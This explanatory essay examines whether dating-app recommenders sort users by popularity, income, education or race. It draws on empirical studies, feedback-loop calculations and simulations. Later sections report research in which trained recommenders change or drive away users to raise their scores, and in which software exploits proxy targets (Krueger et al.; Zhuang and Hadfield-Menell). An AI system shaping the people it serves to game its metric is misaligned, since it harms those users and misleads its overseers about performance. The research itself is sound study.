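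Most members received a handful of messages at most, while a few received far more. A 30-year-old woman in New York got 1,504 in the month, about one every half-hour. Chance doesn't produce gaps that large. If men wrote to women at random and each woman got three messages on average, fewer than one woman in a million would get 15 or more. But members can only write to people they have seen, so part of the gap could come from the site showing certain profiles more often.

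### Writing to people higher up the ranking

Bruch and Newman ranked members with PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages. It gives more weight to a message from someone who is in demand:

score of i = 1 + 0.85 × sum of (score of j ÷ number of people j wrote to)

The sum covers every person j who wrote to i. A man with a score of 2 who wrote to four women adds 0.85 × 2/4, or 0.425, to each woman's score. Since everyone's score depends on other people's, a computer starts with arbitrary scores and recalculates them until they stop changing. Replies count as messages too, because men sent over 80% of first messages and women mostly revealed their preferences by choosing whom to answer. Bruch and Newman then ranked the men and the women in each city separately.

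Rank varied similarly with age, ethnicity and education in all four cities. Women's average rank fell steadily between 18 and 60, while men's rose until about 50. Asian women and white men ranked highest. Men with more education ranked higher, but women with a postgraduate degree ranked below women with an undergraduate degree. A service that sorted these members by popularity would therefore also sort them to some extent by age, ethnicity and education.

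On average, men wrote to women ranked 26% higher than themselves, and women wrote to men ranked 23% higher. People most often wrote to others of about their own rank, and hardly anyone wrote to people far below it. Messages to higher-ranked people usually got no reply. Men were more than twice as likely to get a reply from women ranked below them as from women ranked above them, and their reply rate from higher-ranked women never exceeded 21%. People who aim a little too high and hear back mostly from their equals will tend to end up with their equals, with or without help from software.

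Some of this follows from the way Bruch and Newman measured desirability. They acknowledge that people who receive many messages tend to rank highly, so messages will tend to go to people ranked above the sender. The fall in reply rates may also partly result from the measure, because getting a reply raises the sender's own rank. They argue that the measure didn't guarantee other details, such as the difference between men and women.

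An earlier study by Taylor and colleagues counted first messages and found a correlation between the sender's popularity and the receiver's of 0.37 when men wrote and 0.27 when women wrote. Bruch and Newman object that this doesn't show that people choose their equals, since the correlation would be the same if everyone wrote to people who were more popular than themselves by a fixed amount. Their objection to Taylor's explanation is fair, but popular people still wrote to other popular people more often than chance would produce.

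Both studies describe what members did. Bruch and Newman calculated their ranking afterwards, and their data don't show whether the site's software used a similar ranking.

### What a South Korean app recommended

*Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (Çeldir, Cho and Hwang, 2024) uses data on the actual recommendations made by a South Korean app, which sent each member two profiles a day. Members could filter by things like age, height and religion, but otherwise the app decided whom they saw.

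An earlier version of the study, in Çeldir's *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023), covers 198,857 men and 39,939 women over 15 months. Each recommendation was a card with one photograph and a few basic facts. A member could open the card to read the full profile and then send a message, which the other person could accept or ignore. The app charged for opening cards and sending messages, but not for accepting them.

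Members also rated the people they saw from 1 to 5, and the app averaged these ratings into a simple attractiveness score. Among people of the same sex, age, region, religion and smoking habits who had been on the app equally long, each extra point of attractiveness went with 64% more recommendations. By that estimate, the app would recommend someone who scored two points higher about 2.7 times as often (1.64²). One point is a large difference, roughly the standard deviation of women's scores and somewhat more than that of men's.

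This is much more direct evidence about software than the American messages, but the 64% may be too high. Ratings started at 1, but the lowest score in the data is 0, so members whom nobody had rated probably counted as 0. The app had presumably shown many of them to few people or nobody, so low scores and few recommendations would go together even if the software ignored scores.

Çeldir also uses "bias" for any departure from giving popular and unpopular people an equal chance of being recommended. The app was clearly biased in this sense. But the 64% doesn't show whether it recommended popular people more often than their popularity warranted, or whether it showed popular men to popular women in particular, which it would have to do to pair people of equal popularity.

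### Recommending for revenue or for matches

Çeldir and his colleagues built a model to find out why a service would favour popular people. It divides women into a more popular and a less popular group and treats all men alike. A woman's value to a man is a personal part, which ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, plus a bonus if she is in the popular group. Popular women have better alternatives, so they accept fewer messages. A man writes to a woman only if her value to him, multiplied by the chance that she accepts, exceeds the value of staying single plus the price of a message.

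Suppose the bonus is 0.4, messages are free, and women don't become choosier as their inboxes fill up. In the model, the value of staying single is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that a man writes is simply the woman's average value multiplied by her chance of accepting:

| Woman he sees | Average value | Chance that she accepts | Chance that he writes | Chance of a match |
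|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less popular | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Popular and slightly choosier | 0.9 | 40% | 36% | 14.4% |
| Popular and much choosier | 0.9 | 30% | 27% | 8.1% |

A dating service that earns money from messages does best by showing men popular women, because men write to them more often. This is true whether popular women are slightly or much choosier than other women. A service that aims for matches does best by showing popular women if they are only slightly choosier. If they are much choosier, they turn down too many messages, and the service gets more matches by showing less popular women.

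With these assumptions, either service would show men only one group of women. The recommendations become more even if there is congestion, meaning that women accept a smaller share of messages as they receive more. Men expect this and write less often to women whom the service shows to everybody, so both services gain by spreading men's attention across more women.

Çeldir found signs of congestion on the Korean app, where the average woman received 10.9 messages and the average man 0.03. Acceptance rates were 0.23 percentage points lower for each extra message received. But the calculation included only people who had accepted at least one message, which probably exaggerates the effect of congestion. Anyone in that group who received a single message must have accepted it, a rate of 100%, while someone who received ten could have a rate as low as 10%.

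To compare the goals under more realistic conditions, Çeldir trained a random forest on members' past behaviour, including patterns found by collaborative filtering. He then simulated 15 months of the app under three rules. One picked the profiles most likely to lead to a paid message, another those most likely to lead to an accepted message, and the third picked at random. Here, a member is "popular" if their score is above the average for their sex.

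| Rule for choosing profiles | Popular women among the women shown to men | Popular men among the men shown to women | Accepted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most revenue | 69% | 68% | 126,000 |
| Most matches | 52% | 66% | 157,000 |
| Random | 45% | 43% | 52,000 |

Çeldir calculates that popular women were 70% choosier than other women about sending and accepting messages, while popular men were only 19% choosier than other men. Aiming for matches instead of revenue therefore greatly reduced how often men saw popular women but hardly changed which men the women saw, a difference that fits the model.

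These results don't establish that a service must favour popular people to produce matches. The random rule ignored compatibility as well as popularity, so we can't use it to estimate how many matches a service would lose if it showed everyone equally often but still chose suitable pairs. The simulation also used the same model to choose profiles and to determine how members reacted to them, so the model's mistakes couldn't reduce the number of simulated matches. On a real app, some of the predicted matches would fail.

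Under the revenue rule, about two-thirds of the profiles that members of either sex saw belonged to popular people. This is closer to recommending Adam and Clara to everybody than to pairing them with each other. Any sorting into couples of equal popularity would then come mostly from members' own answers. On the real app, popular women accepted 7.8% of messages and other women accepted 13%.

### Displaying popularity to members

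Some services also show members how popular a person is. Bojd and Yoganarasimhan (2021), in *Star-Cursed Lovers*, studied an American app that put four men and four women in a virtual room and gave them 90 seconds to rank the people of the other sex. The app filled the rooms by age and location, without regard to popularity, then used the rankings to compute a stable matching. It displayed one to three stars next to each person, based on the average rank they had received in earlier games.

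Bojd and Yoganarasimhan used records of 94,386 games from 2014 and 2015 rather than an experiment. They compared the same person's results when the app displayed different numbers of stars for that person, which controls for lasting differences between people, such as looks. The number of stars changed for 3,494 of the 24,653 users.

Players ranked a person slightly lower with three stars than with two, and the odds of reaching any given rank or better fell by about 5%. But after the game, the odds that the person's match would write first roughly doubled, and the odds of a reply to the person's own first message rose by about half. Bojd and Yoganarasimhan think players liked popular people but were afraid of being turned down. Someone answering a message has no such fear, because the other person has already shown interest. The drop in rankings also came mainly from players who had had few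 successful conversations before.

Chance could produce part of such a small drop. A person with two stars earns the third after a lucky run of good rankings, and later rankings tend to return to normal. That wouldn't explain why messages and replies increased.

Fear of rejection mattered little on the site that Hitsch and colleagues studied, but that site didn't use stars to show how popular people were. If stars make less popular people avoid the partners they want most, showing them could increase sorting by popularity without changing anyone's preferences. Bojd and Yoganarasimhan measured the average effect on how people were ranked, not whether the resulting couples were more equal in popularity.

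### Income and education among couples who met online

Evidence that dating software pairs people by wealth is much weaker than evidence that it favours popular people. The Korean data contained no incomes, so Çeldir couldn't check whether the app recommended rich people more often or to each other. Most other research compares couples who met online with couples who met elsewhere, more often on education than on income.

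*Online Exogamy Reconsidered* (Thomas, 2019) reports that more than a third of recently formed American couples had met online. Thomas used surveys from 2009 and 2017 that asked how couples had met, and adjusted for the diversity of their area. He found that couples who had met online were more likely to differ in race, religion and whether they had a college degree, though they were closer in age.

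Other countries mostly show the same pattern for education. In Australia, Germany, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as in the United States, couples who met online were more likely to differ in education, according to earlier research summarized in *How couples meet and assortative mating in Canada*. In South Korea, they were less likely to differ.

These comparisons can't rule out that dating software matches people by class to some extent. We might expect strong matching by class to make online couples more alike in education than others, but weaker matching might not, because people who meet offline are already sorted by school, work and neighbourhood. Suppose that in 75% of couples who meet offline, either both partners have a degree or neither does. Among members of a dating service, the share might be 60% if they found each other unaided and 68% if software chose whom they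 saw. The software would then have increased sorting by education, but the online couples would still be more mixed than the offline ones.

People who join dating services may also differ from those who don't in ways that affect whom they choose. Education is an imperfect proxy for income, particularly among the young, whose earnings may change a great deal. Even when a survey measures a couple's incomes directly, those incomes may be more or less alike than when the partners met, because people often change their working hours after they get together or have children.

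Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino (2024), in *Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.*, did include income. They estimated how preferences and sorting had changed, using a model in which people put effort into reaching particular kinds of partner instead of meeting at random. They found that preferences moved towards partners with similar income, education and skills between 1960 and 2020, but that there was negligible change in either preferences or sorting between 2008 and 2021, while online dating was spreading.

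That counts against a large effect of online dating as a whole, but a small one would be hard to see in national figures. If a third of new couples met online, any change among them would appear at only a third of its size in the average for all new couples. It would be smaller still in figures for all married couples, many of whom met before dating apps existed. Other changes in society could also have cancelled out the effect.

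In another version of the paper, Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that people's efforts to reach particular partners make couples' incomes less unequal than random pairing would, because many people with low incomes marry people with high ones. Women put a lot of effort into reaching the most desirable men, while men put in less and looked for women similar to themselves. So strong competition for partners doesn't necessarily pair rich people with each other. The weak correlations that Hitsch and colleagues found between partners' incomes are consistent with this.

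### Separating the software from its users

*The rise of online dating and heterogamous marriages* (2026) does more than the other studies to separate the effect of dating platforms from differences in who uses them. The researchers used the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to compare how marriages changed as exposure to each platform grew. They controlled for lasting differences between the groups being compared and for changes that affected all of them. They found a sizeable link between exposure and interracial marriage, though its size varied by platform, and weaker evidence that online dating had changed how similar spouses were in education.

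They also asked people about their past relationships, preferences and use of dating services, which let them compare partners the same person had met online and offline. According to the 2025 version, this comparison accounts for lasting differences between people who date online and people who don't. It can't account for changes within a person, such as when someone decides to look for a different kind of partner and then joins a dating app.

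People who met their spouse online were more likely to be in an interracial marriage, except for those who strongly preferred their own race. These people tended to filter their searches by race, and they married within their own group. The service sorted them by race because they explicitly asked it to. Someone who knew only how the couples had met could easily mistake this for a rule the software had learned.

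The comparison concerns race, and none of these studies of couples records which profiles the software showed. They therefore can't separate the software's effect from users' own choices, for income or for education. The Korean study can do this for popularity because it counts what the app recommended before anyone responded.

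## How do feedback loops strengthen an unintended sorting?

A dating service's ranking determines which profiles people see, only those profiles can receive likes, and the likes help determine the next ranking. The service therefore collects the most data about the people it already ranks highly. This loop can make a chance difference between people permanent, or turn a small real difference into a large difference in attention.

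### Two equally popular people

Suppose half of all viewers like A's profile and half like B's. A service shows each profile to ten people, and by chance A gets six likes and B gets four. (Two equally popular profiles like these would tie only about 18% of the time.) From then on, the service always shows the profile with the higher share of likes, so it shows A, which has 60% to B's 40%. B's share can't change while nobody sees B, so the service returns to B only if A's share falls below 40%.

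To find out how often that happens, we can give A a score that rises by 3 with each like and falls by 2 with each rejection. Two likes for every three rejections is a 40% share and gives a score of zero, so a negative score means A's share is below 40%. A starts with 6 likes and 4 rejections, which gives a score of 6 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 10. Each new viewer is equally likely to add 3 points or subtract 2, so the score follows a random walk that rises by half a point per viewer on average.

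A can lose the lead only through early bad luck. At the start, six rejections in a row would be enough, and the chance of that is 1 in 64. Once A has 50 likes from 100 viewers, the score is 50, and it would take 26 rejections in a row for A to lose the lead. By then, the chance that A will ever lose it is roughly 1 in 5,000.

To get the chance from the start, choose a number z between 0 and 1 such that z^score stays the same on average from one viewer to the next:

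½z³ + ½z⁻² = 1

The solution is z ≈ 0.8484, so z^score starts at 0.8484¹⁰, or 0.193. If A keeps the lead for ever, the score grows without limit and z^score shrinks to zero. If A loses the lead, the score has just dropped to −1 or −2, where z^score is 1.18 or 1.39. The average over both outcomes must still be 0.193, so if p is the chance that A loses the lead:

p × (a number between 1.18 and 1.39) = 0.193

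This puts p between 14% and 16%, and an exact calculation gives 15%. In the other 85% of runs, the service never shows B again.

This calculation doesn't depend on how many viewers would actually like B. Even if 60% of them would have liked B, the service would still drop B for good in 85% of the runs that began with six likes for A and four for B.

The error also affects whom A and B meet. In the service's records, A's popularity will be near 50% and B's will stay at 40%. Software that maximises mutual likes would therefore introduce A to people who are more popular than those it introduces to B.

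Occasional random showings prevent this. Suppose the service picks one of the two at random for every tenth viewer, which gives B at least 5% of all showings. After 1,000 more viewers, about 50 of them will have seen B even if A led throughout. On average, B's record will then be 29 likes from 60 viewers, or 48%, and A's will be 50%. As the random showings continue, both records approach the true figure and the lead can change hands. Even if only 30% of viewers really liked B, the service would lose only about one like per 100 showings in total.

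Random showings correct errors that arose by chance, but they don't equalise attention when viewers really prefer one person. In the invented example about Breeze, 11.6% of viewers liked a light-skinned person's profile and 8.4% liked a dark-skinned person's, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. A service that had learned these rates, and chose between two such people in the same way, would give the light-skinned person 95% of the showings, a ratio of 19 to 1.

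### Software that learns from its own recommendations

A feedback loop can also make people's choices more alike even when their tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. At each step, 100 simulated users each picked one item, such as a film, and ten new items appeared. Each item had a fixed value to each user, which the user could judge almost perfectly before choosing. But users also favoured items near the top of the list. A user would pick the second item over the first only if it was worth about 1.7 times as much to them, and the tenth over the first only if it was worth over six times as much.

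The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender, including collaborative filtering and a simple ranking by popularity, with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes. In one version, they trained each recommender on users' choices once, halfway through. In the other, they retrained it at every step after the first ten, so its own lists had influenced most of the choices in its data.

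To measure how much two users' choices overlapped, they used the formula that Xia and colleagues had applied to messages. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should choose similar things. Recommenders trained only once raised the overlap slightly above the ideal level for a while. With repeated training, all four kept it above that level, and users got no more value from their choices. Users who got the least value generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbour.

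In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender. Their results differed in detail, but repeated learning again made choices much more alike. A programming error or a lucky run is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the simulated users are no more realistic than before, since both teams made the same assumptions about them. Lucherini and colleagues also note that quantitative studies of real services have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a recommender keeps showing people more of what they already chose.

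Replacing the software may not end a loop. Chaney and colleagues warn that testing a recommender on data collected under an older one favours systems that resemble the older one. A dating service that dropped the rule in the example would still have hundreds of likes for A on file and only four for B. A new model trained on the number of likes would put A first again. To avoid this, the service would also have to record how often it had shown each person and adjust for it.

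In dating, unlike in these simulations, most admirers of a popular person have to find someone else. A feedback loop could therefore make people's likes much more similar than their eventual partners.

### Recommending people round after round

Recommending people to one another can widen a gap between groups. In 2018, Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau of Columbia University published a study of 554,000 Instagram users. The data came from 2014 and 2015, before Instagram suggested accounts, so the team believed it showed how people connected without a recommender, according to NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers*. Women made up 54% of the users, but their share shrank at higher levels of popularity. When the researchers applied two common recommendation methods to the network, the gap in connections between men and women grew, as Stoica reports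 in her lecture slides. Recommendations also made such gaps grow faster, according to The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018).

In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) followed the feedback loop over 20 rounds. They started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and linked two people if one had posted on the other's page. They then changed some links and group labels to create networks with minorities of different sizes and habits. In every round, a random fifth of users received three recommendations, all friends of friends, and each added about one new link. The recommender then learned from the enlarged network.

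A minority whose members mostly linked to each other received more than its share of recommendations, and its share grew. A minority whose members mostly linked to outsiders received slightly less than its share. This may seem backwards, but some arithmetic on the starting networks helps to explain it. In one of them, the minority made up 10% of users and kept half of its links within the group, while the majority linked to people regardless of group. If everyone had equally many links to give, the minority would receive:

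0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

Ten percent of the people start with 14% of the links, and the recommender increases that share. In another network, the minority made up 30% of users and kept only 5% of its links within the group. By the same calculation, it started with 22.5% of the links, less than its share of users.

A loop may therefore help or harm a minority, depending on who is ahead when it begins. In the Breeze example, dark-skinned users were 10% of members but would receive only about 7% of the likes if everyone saw everyone. A recommender that learned from those likes would probably reduce their share of attention. Fabbri and colleagues counted how often minority members appeared in recommendations, but not who saw them. A group could appear more often overall but still mostly to its own members.

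Within each group, attention became concentrated on a few people. In the minority that made up 10% of its network, the most popular 1% received over 75% of the group's recommendations after five rounds of collaborative filtering or of a method behind Twitter's "who to follow" suggestions. With a method based on shared contacts, concentration grew much more slowly, but the top 20% still received 75%. Picking friends of friends at random gave similar results to the shared-contacts method, probably because well-connected people are friends of friends to many users. Random recommendations spread attention evenly only if the service draws them from everyone.

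These simulations didn't let people refuse a link or remove one, and both would weaken the loop on a dating service. On a reciprocal recommender, popular people with full inboxes answer a smaller share of messages. If the service ranks people by conversations instead of likes, that lower reply rate will count against them, and the service may recommend them to fewer people. The South Korean app recommended highly rated people more often, but nobody has measured how much of that came from a loop.

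### Can filtering change whom people want?

Unlike the simulated users, whose tastes never changed, real users might change theirs. In *Dating Through the Filters* (2021), the philosopher Karim Nader argues that collaborative filtering can make people's romantic behaviour more uniform and deepen racial bias. The evidence for some steps of his argument is much better than for others.

Nader begins by assuming that dating apps use collaborative filtering, as shops and film services do. He acknowledges that the public usually can't inspect the apps' algorithms, so he infers this from how the apps behave. The apps' methods have changed since. Tinder now says it optimises only for conversations, although a system with that target could still learn from the choices of similar users.

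Next, Nader argues that such software will group users by race without any data on race, because people of the same race tend to choose similarly. The evidence about users' choices is strong. On OkCupid between 2009 and 2014, people generally preferred others of their own race, and most groups of men rated black women's profiles less favourably than other women's. In another study he cites, black users were ten times as likely to contact white users as white users were to contact black ones. But these figures don't show that any app's software formed racial groups, and Nader's main example of an app, Coffee Meets Bagel, asked members for their ethnicity and deliberately used it.

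The argument also requires recommendations to change what people do. Nader cites figures such as the 35% of Amazon's sales that came from recommendations, but customers might have bought many of those products anyway. An OkCupid experiment is better evidence. When the site told people they were a good match, they acted as if they were, even when the site had calculated that they weren't. So a recommendation can affect how two people treat each other, though the experiment doesn't show that it affects whom they will want later.

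Nader bases the claim that behaviour becomes more uniform on the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, which did not model dating and kept everyone's tastes fixed. In the last step of the loop, people who mostly see their own race will match with their own race more often, and the software will treat those matches as further evidence of what they want. The loop with A and B works the same way. This step would follow if the earlier ones were true, but nobody has observed it on a dating service. The idea that users' desires themselves change rests on comparisons with research on implicit bias and on YouTube's recommendations.

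In a summary of the essay, Nader calls it conceptual and says that researchers need to do more empirical work. Research on American couples has so far found little sign of a large effect, but it doesn't rule one out, because the software could have narrowed people's choices while online dating as a whole widened them.

To test the argument, a service would have to separate changes in users' tastes from changes in their opportunities. If a man likes only white women after a year on an app, his taste may have narrowed, or the app may have stopped showing him anyone else. The service can't tell which from his likes alone. It would help to show him a random selection of women at the beginning and end of the year. Nader favours mixing in random profiles for another reason, to let users explore beyond the matches the algorithm rates as safe.

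### Raising the score by changing the users

Changes in a recommender's users can also raise its score. Suppose a service predicts likes correctly 80% of the time for 500 users and 60% of the time for another 500. Its average accuracy is 70%. If half of the second group get poor suggestions and leave, the average rises to about 73%, although the service hasn't become better at predicting anyone. If they all stay but come to like more predictable profiles, so that the service is right about them 70% of the time, the average rises to 75%.

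*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when machine learning will exploit such opportunities. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. The algorithm has an incentive to cause this shift whenever doing so would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it, for example because it learns only from immediate results. Changing the training method can then reveal the incentive, even if the target stays the same.

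The researchers designed two simple tests. In the first, a program repeatedly guessed two random numbers that were each zero on average, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round, so a poor guess in one round made the next one easier.

The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, in which a program played against its own previous move:

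| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the program to count only the current reward, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperation was the unwanted behaviour because it meant giving up reward now to improve the program's future situation.

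Krueger and colleagues ran both tests with ordinary training and with population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side and copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth at regular intervals. They varied the number of programs and the length of the intervals. Ordinary training almost never produced the unwanted behaviour in these runs, but population-based training often did, especially with many programs and short intervals.

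No program had to plan ahead for this to happen. A program that had cooperated in earlier rounds was in a better position when the training method compared results, so the method was more likely to copy it. The effect appeared even when the method compared programs after every round, because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and is collecting the benefit. A different learning method also cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs without any copying between programs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. (This isn't goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something its designers didn't intend.)

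The remedy tested was context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round. A program that sacrifices reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next program, so training is less likely to select it. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen under ordinary training. The main exception was a group of only ten programs compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

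The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in similar articles. Users also came back more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender was trained to predict clicks accurately. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Population-based training changed users more than ordinary training only once recommenders were right more than 60% of the time. Below that, it changed them less.

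Krueger and colleagues built their simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it can't show how easily real people change. It does show that the choice of training method can affect how much the simulated users change. A dating company could create similar conditions without population-based training. If it ran several versions of its software in different cities for months and kept the one with the most conversations per user, it might select a version that had driven away people who rarely reply. None of the evidence from real services shows that this has happened.

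Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in the news simulation. The researchers think it was unsuitable there because each copy of the service soon had different users, so a recommender that suited one copy no longer suited the next. A dating company that rotated its software between cities would have this problem from the first day, because each city has different users.

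## When does an unintended pattern count as an objective?

Suppose a journalist finds that a dating app introduces rich people mostly to other rich people, and writes that it "pairs people by wealth". The sentence could mean at least five things:

| Meaning | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed design choice | Engineers add points to pairs with similar incomes, and the company keeps quiet about it | The app's ranking differs from the one its stated target would produce |
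| Side effect of the stated target | The app maximises conversations, and people with similar incomes talk for longer | The pattern changes when engineers change the target |
| Feature the model relies on | The model predicts likes partly from holiday photographs | Predictions change when only the photographs change |
| Learned goal | The model keeps pairing rich with rich in a new city where this produces fewer conversations | The pattern persists although it lowers the score on the target |
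| Internal search | The model itself compares possible couples and picks those with the most similar incomes | Researchers find the search, and what it scores, inside the model |

The same pattern can have any of these origins, or several at once. If a company notices a side effect and decides to keep it, the pattern becomes a design choice. Only a learned goal or an internal search would give the software an objective of its own.

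### Undisclosed choices and profitable mismatches

A dating company may have a financial reason not to disclose its pairing rule. In the blog post *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, the programmer Griffith argues that an app loses a customer whenever it finds someone a lasting partner, so it earns more by suggesting people who are almost right.

In *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, Gieselmann (2025) worked out when this would be profitable. In her model, one company controls the market, knows how desirable everyone is, and earns money from each user in every round of searching, through fees or advertising. Everyone agrees on who is desirable, and the value of a match to each partner is the product of the two partners' desirability. If high-ranked people count as 2 and low-ranked people as 1, a match between two high-ranked people is worth 4 to each, a mixed match 2, and a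 match between two low-ranked people 1.

Suppose three low-ranked people join for every high-ranked one, the app earns 0.5 per user per round, and almost nobody quits for other reasons. If the app immediately introduced people of equal rank, everyone would search for one round, and the app would earn 4 × 0.5 = 2 from each group of four.

The app can earn more by showing high-ranked people an equal only a quarter of the time. Finding one takes four rounds on average and costs 2. That leaves them with 4 − 2 = 2, the same as they would get from a low-ranked partner, so they are just willing to keep searching for an equal. Low-ranked people see an equal half the time, search for two rounds on average, and pay 1, which is all their match is worth. The app now earns 2 + 3 × 1 = 5.

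The couples in this example still match in rank, but they find each other later. If equal numbers of high-ranked and low-ranked people joined, the most profitable rule would also lead some high-ranked people to settle for low-ranked partners.

Introducing equals immediately is the most profitable rule if the app can charge each person the full value of the match. In the first example, the app would earn 4 + 3 × 1 = 7. Gieselmann gives reasons apps may be unable to charge that much, such as users' reluctance to pay large sums online and Apple's limit of $999.99 on purchases inside an app. A company that wants to prolong searching therefore has a reason to sort people less, at least in what it shows them. Finding that an app mostly introduces equals wouldn't show that it was prolonging searches for profit.

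Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, compared a service that maximises users' satisfaction with one that maximises how many of them come back. They assumed that people leave for good after a terrible match or a perfect one. In one version of their model, a user whose match has quality u, between 0 and 1, returns with probability u(1 − u). Users return 9% of the time after a match of quality 0.9 and 25% of the time after one of quality 0.5, so the service that maximises returns would choose the mediocre match.

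For this version, they proved that users would still get at least 18% of the highest possible total satisfaction, however many people joined. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the typical loss could be much smaller. Competition also helps in their model. If disappointed users go to a rival and rarely return, the service does best by offering good matches.

They then tested the two rules on people, with slot machines standing in for partners. Participants played ten rounds in groups of six, half under each rule. In each round they could stay with their machine, ask for another, or stop and take 6 cents for every round left. The rule that maximised requests for another machine produced at least 50% more of them, but players earned less than they would have under random assignment. The rule that maximised satisfaction paid up to twice as much. But the algorithms had every machine's average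 payout, and a machine can't reject a player, so both goals would be harder to pursue in a real service.

These studies show what a company could gain from a hidden rule, while Tinder's patent comes closer to showing what one company considered. Rad and Badeen (2018), in *Matching process system and method*, describe a system that could ask about users' ethnicity and the education they want in a partner, score profiles, and evaluate how attractive potential matches are. But the patent's legal claims cover swiping through a stack of profiles, not a formula for pairing people, and a company need not use everything its patent describes.

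AI Equality Toolbox's *The social impact of development practices on dating* summarizes a doctoral thesis on Tinder's algorithm. It lists scores for physical attractiveness, IQ and similarity, among others, and warns that giving income or education more weight would lead a system to match low earners with each other. The summary is a second-hand account of what such weights could do, so it doesn't establish that Tinder ever used them.

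An auditor with access to an app's software could check for a hidden rule by re-ranking the candidates using only the stated target. If the app's real lists contain more pairs with similar incomes than the new lists do, something else is affecting the order. If both contain equally many, the stated target is enough to explain the pattern.

### Goodhart's law and what a target leaves out

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose half of an app's 100 long conversations lead to a date. The app then starts to favour people who have long conversations, including many who enjoy chatting but never meet anyone. It might end up with 200 long conversations but only 40 dates, because selecting for long conversations made them a worse sign of a date.

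Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about targets that omit something people value. It can be illustrated with an app whose designers value both conversations and mixing between rich and poor, but whose software maximises only conversations. Suppose the two compete for a limited number of introductions, so that conversations² + mixing² can't exceed 100, and the designers' satisfaction is the sum of the two:

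| Stage | Conversations (the target) | Mixing (left out) | Designers' satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Middle | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Late | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The target rises at every stage, but satisfaction rises and then falls. At the start, one more unit of conversation reduces mixing by about 0.3 units. By the late stage it reduces mixing by about 3.4 units, and the software still makes the trade because mixing doesn't count towards its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender of online content whose target combines advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. As the software pursues this target, the diversity of content and the community's well-being eventually decline.

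In the table, the loss is limited because mixing can't fall below zero. The theorem shows that satisfaction can fall below any given level, but it requires several assumptions. People must value every attribute, and the attributes must depend on the same scarce resource. The software must raise the target as far as possible. A large enough change in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable result, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

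The assumption about competition matters most for dating. The theorem gives no reason to expect sorting by wealth if people talk just as long to partners with different incomes, because the software then gains nothing by reducing mixing. But if they talk longer to partners with similar incomes, each introduction between a rich and a poor person reduces the time people spend talking, and the software will make fewer of them.

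Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss if the software leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if they keep updating the target to include whatever matters most at the time. In the example, the designers would stop pushing for conversations once the two attributes were equal, at about 7.1 each. This works only if the software doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react.

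Rewarding a step towards a goal can lead a system to pursue the step instead of the goal, even when the reward for the step is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its final goal and a twentieth as much for staying at an intermediate one. A dating app might similarly give its software 100 points for a relationship and 5 points for each week that a user spends chatting. If someone who finds a relationship then stays off the app for 100 weeks, the software averages 1 point a week from that user. It would average 5 points a week by keeping the user chatting.

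A side effect can also reproduce a pattern from outside the software. Griffith recalls building a job site's recommender, which suggested jobs that people with similar interests had viewed. He says it automated the social divisions that human recruiters had relied on, and compares it to "an old boys' network, except everyone was one of the old boys". He gives no figures for which jobs it showed to whom, but says it succeeded at what the site had asked for.

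To test whether sorting is a side effect of the target, engineers can change the target while keeping the users and data the same. If the sorting disappears, it came from the target. In the four-person example, software that maximised mutual likes paired Adam with Clara, but that pairing had no advantage under the ordinary average.

### Features that help to predict the target

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, and nothing else, changes its predictions. An auditor could replace a distant beach in a user's photograph with a local park and see whether the app introduces the user to different people. If it does, the model is using the beach, though it may be using it as a sign that the user likes to travel, not that the user is wealthy.

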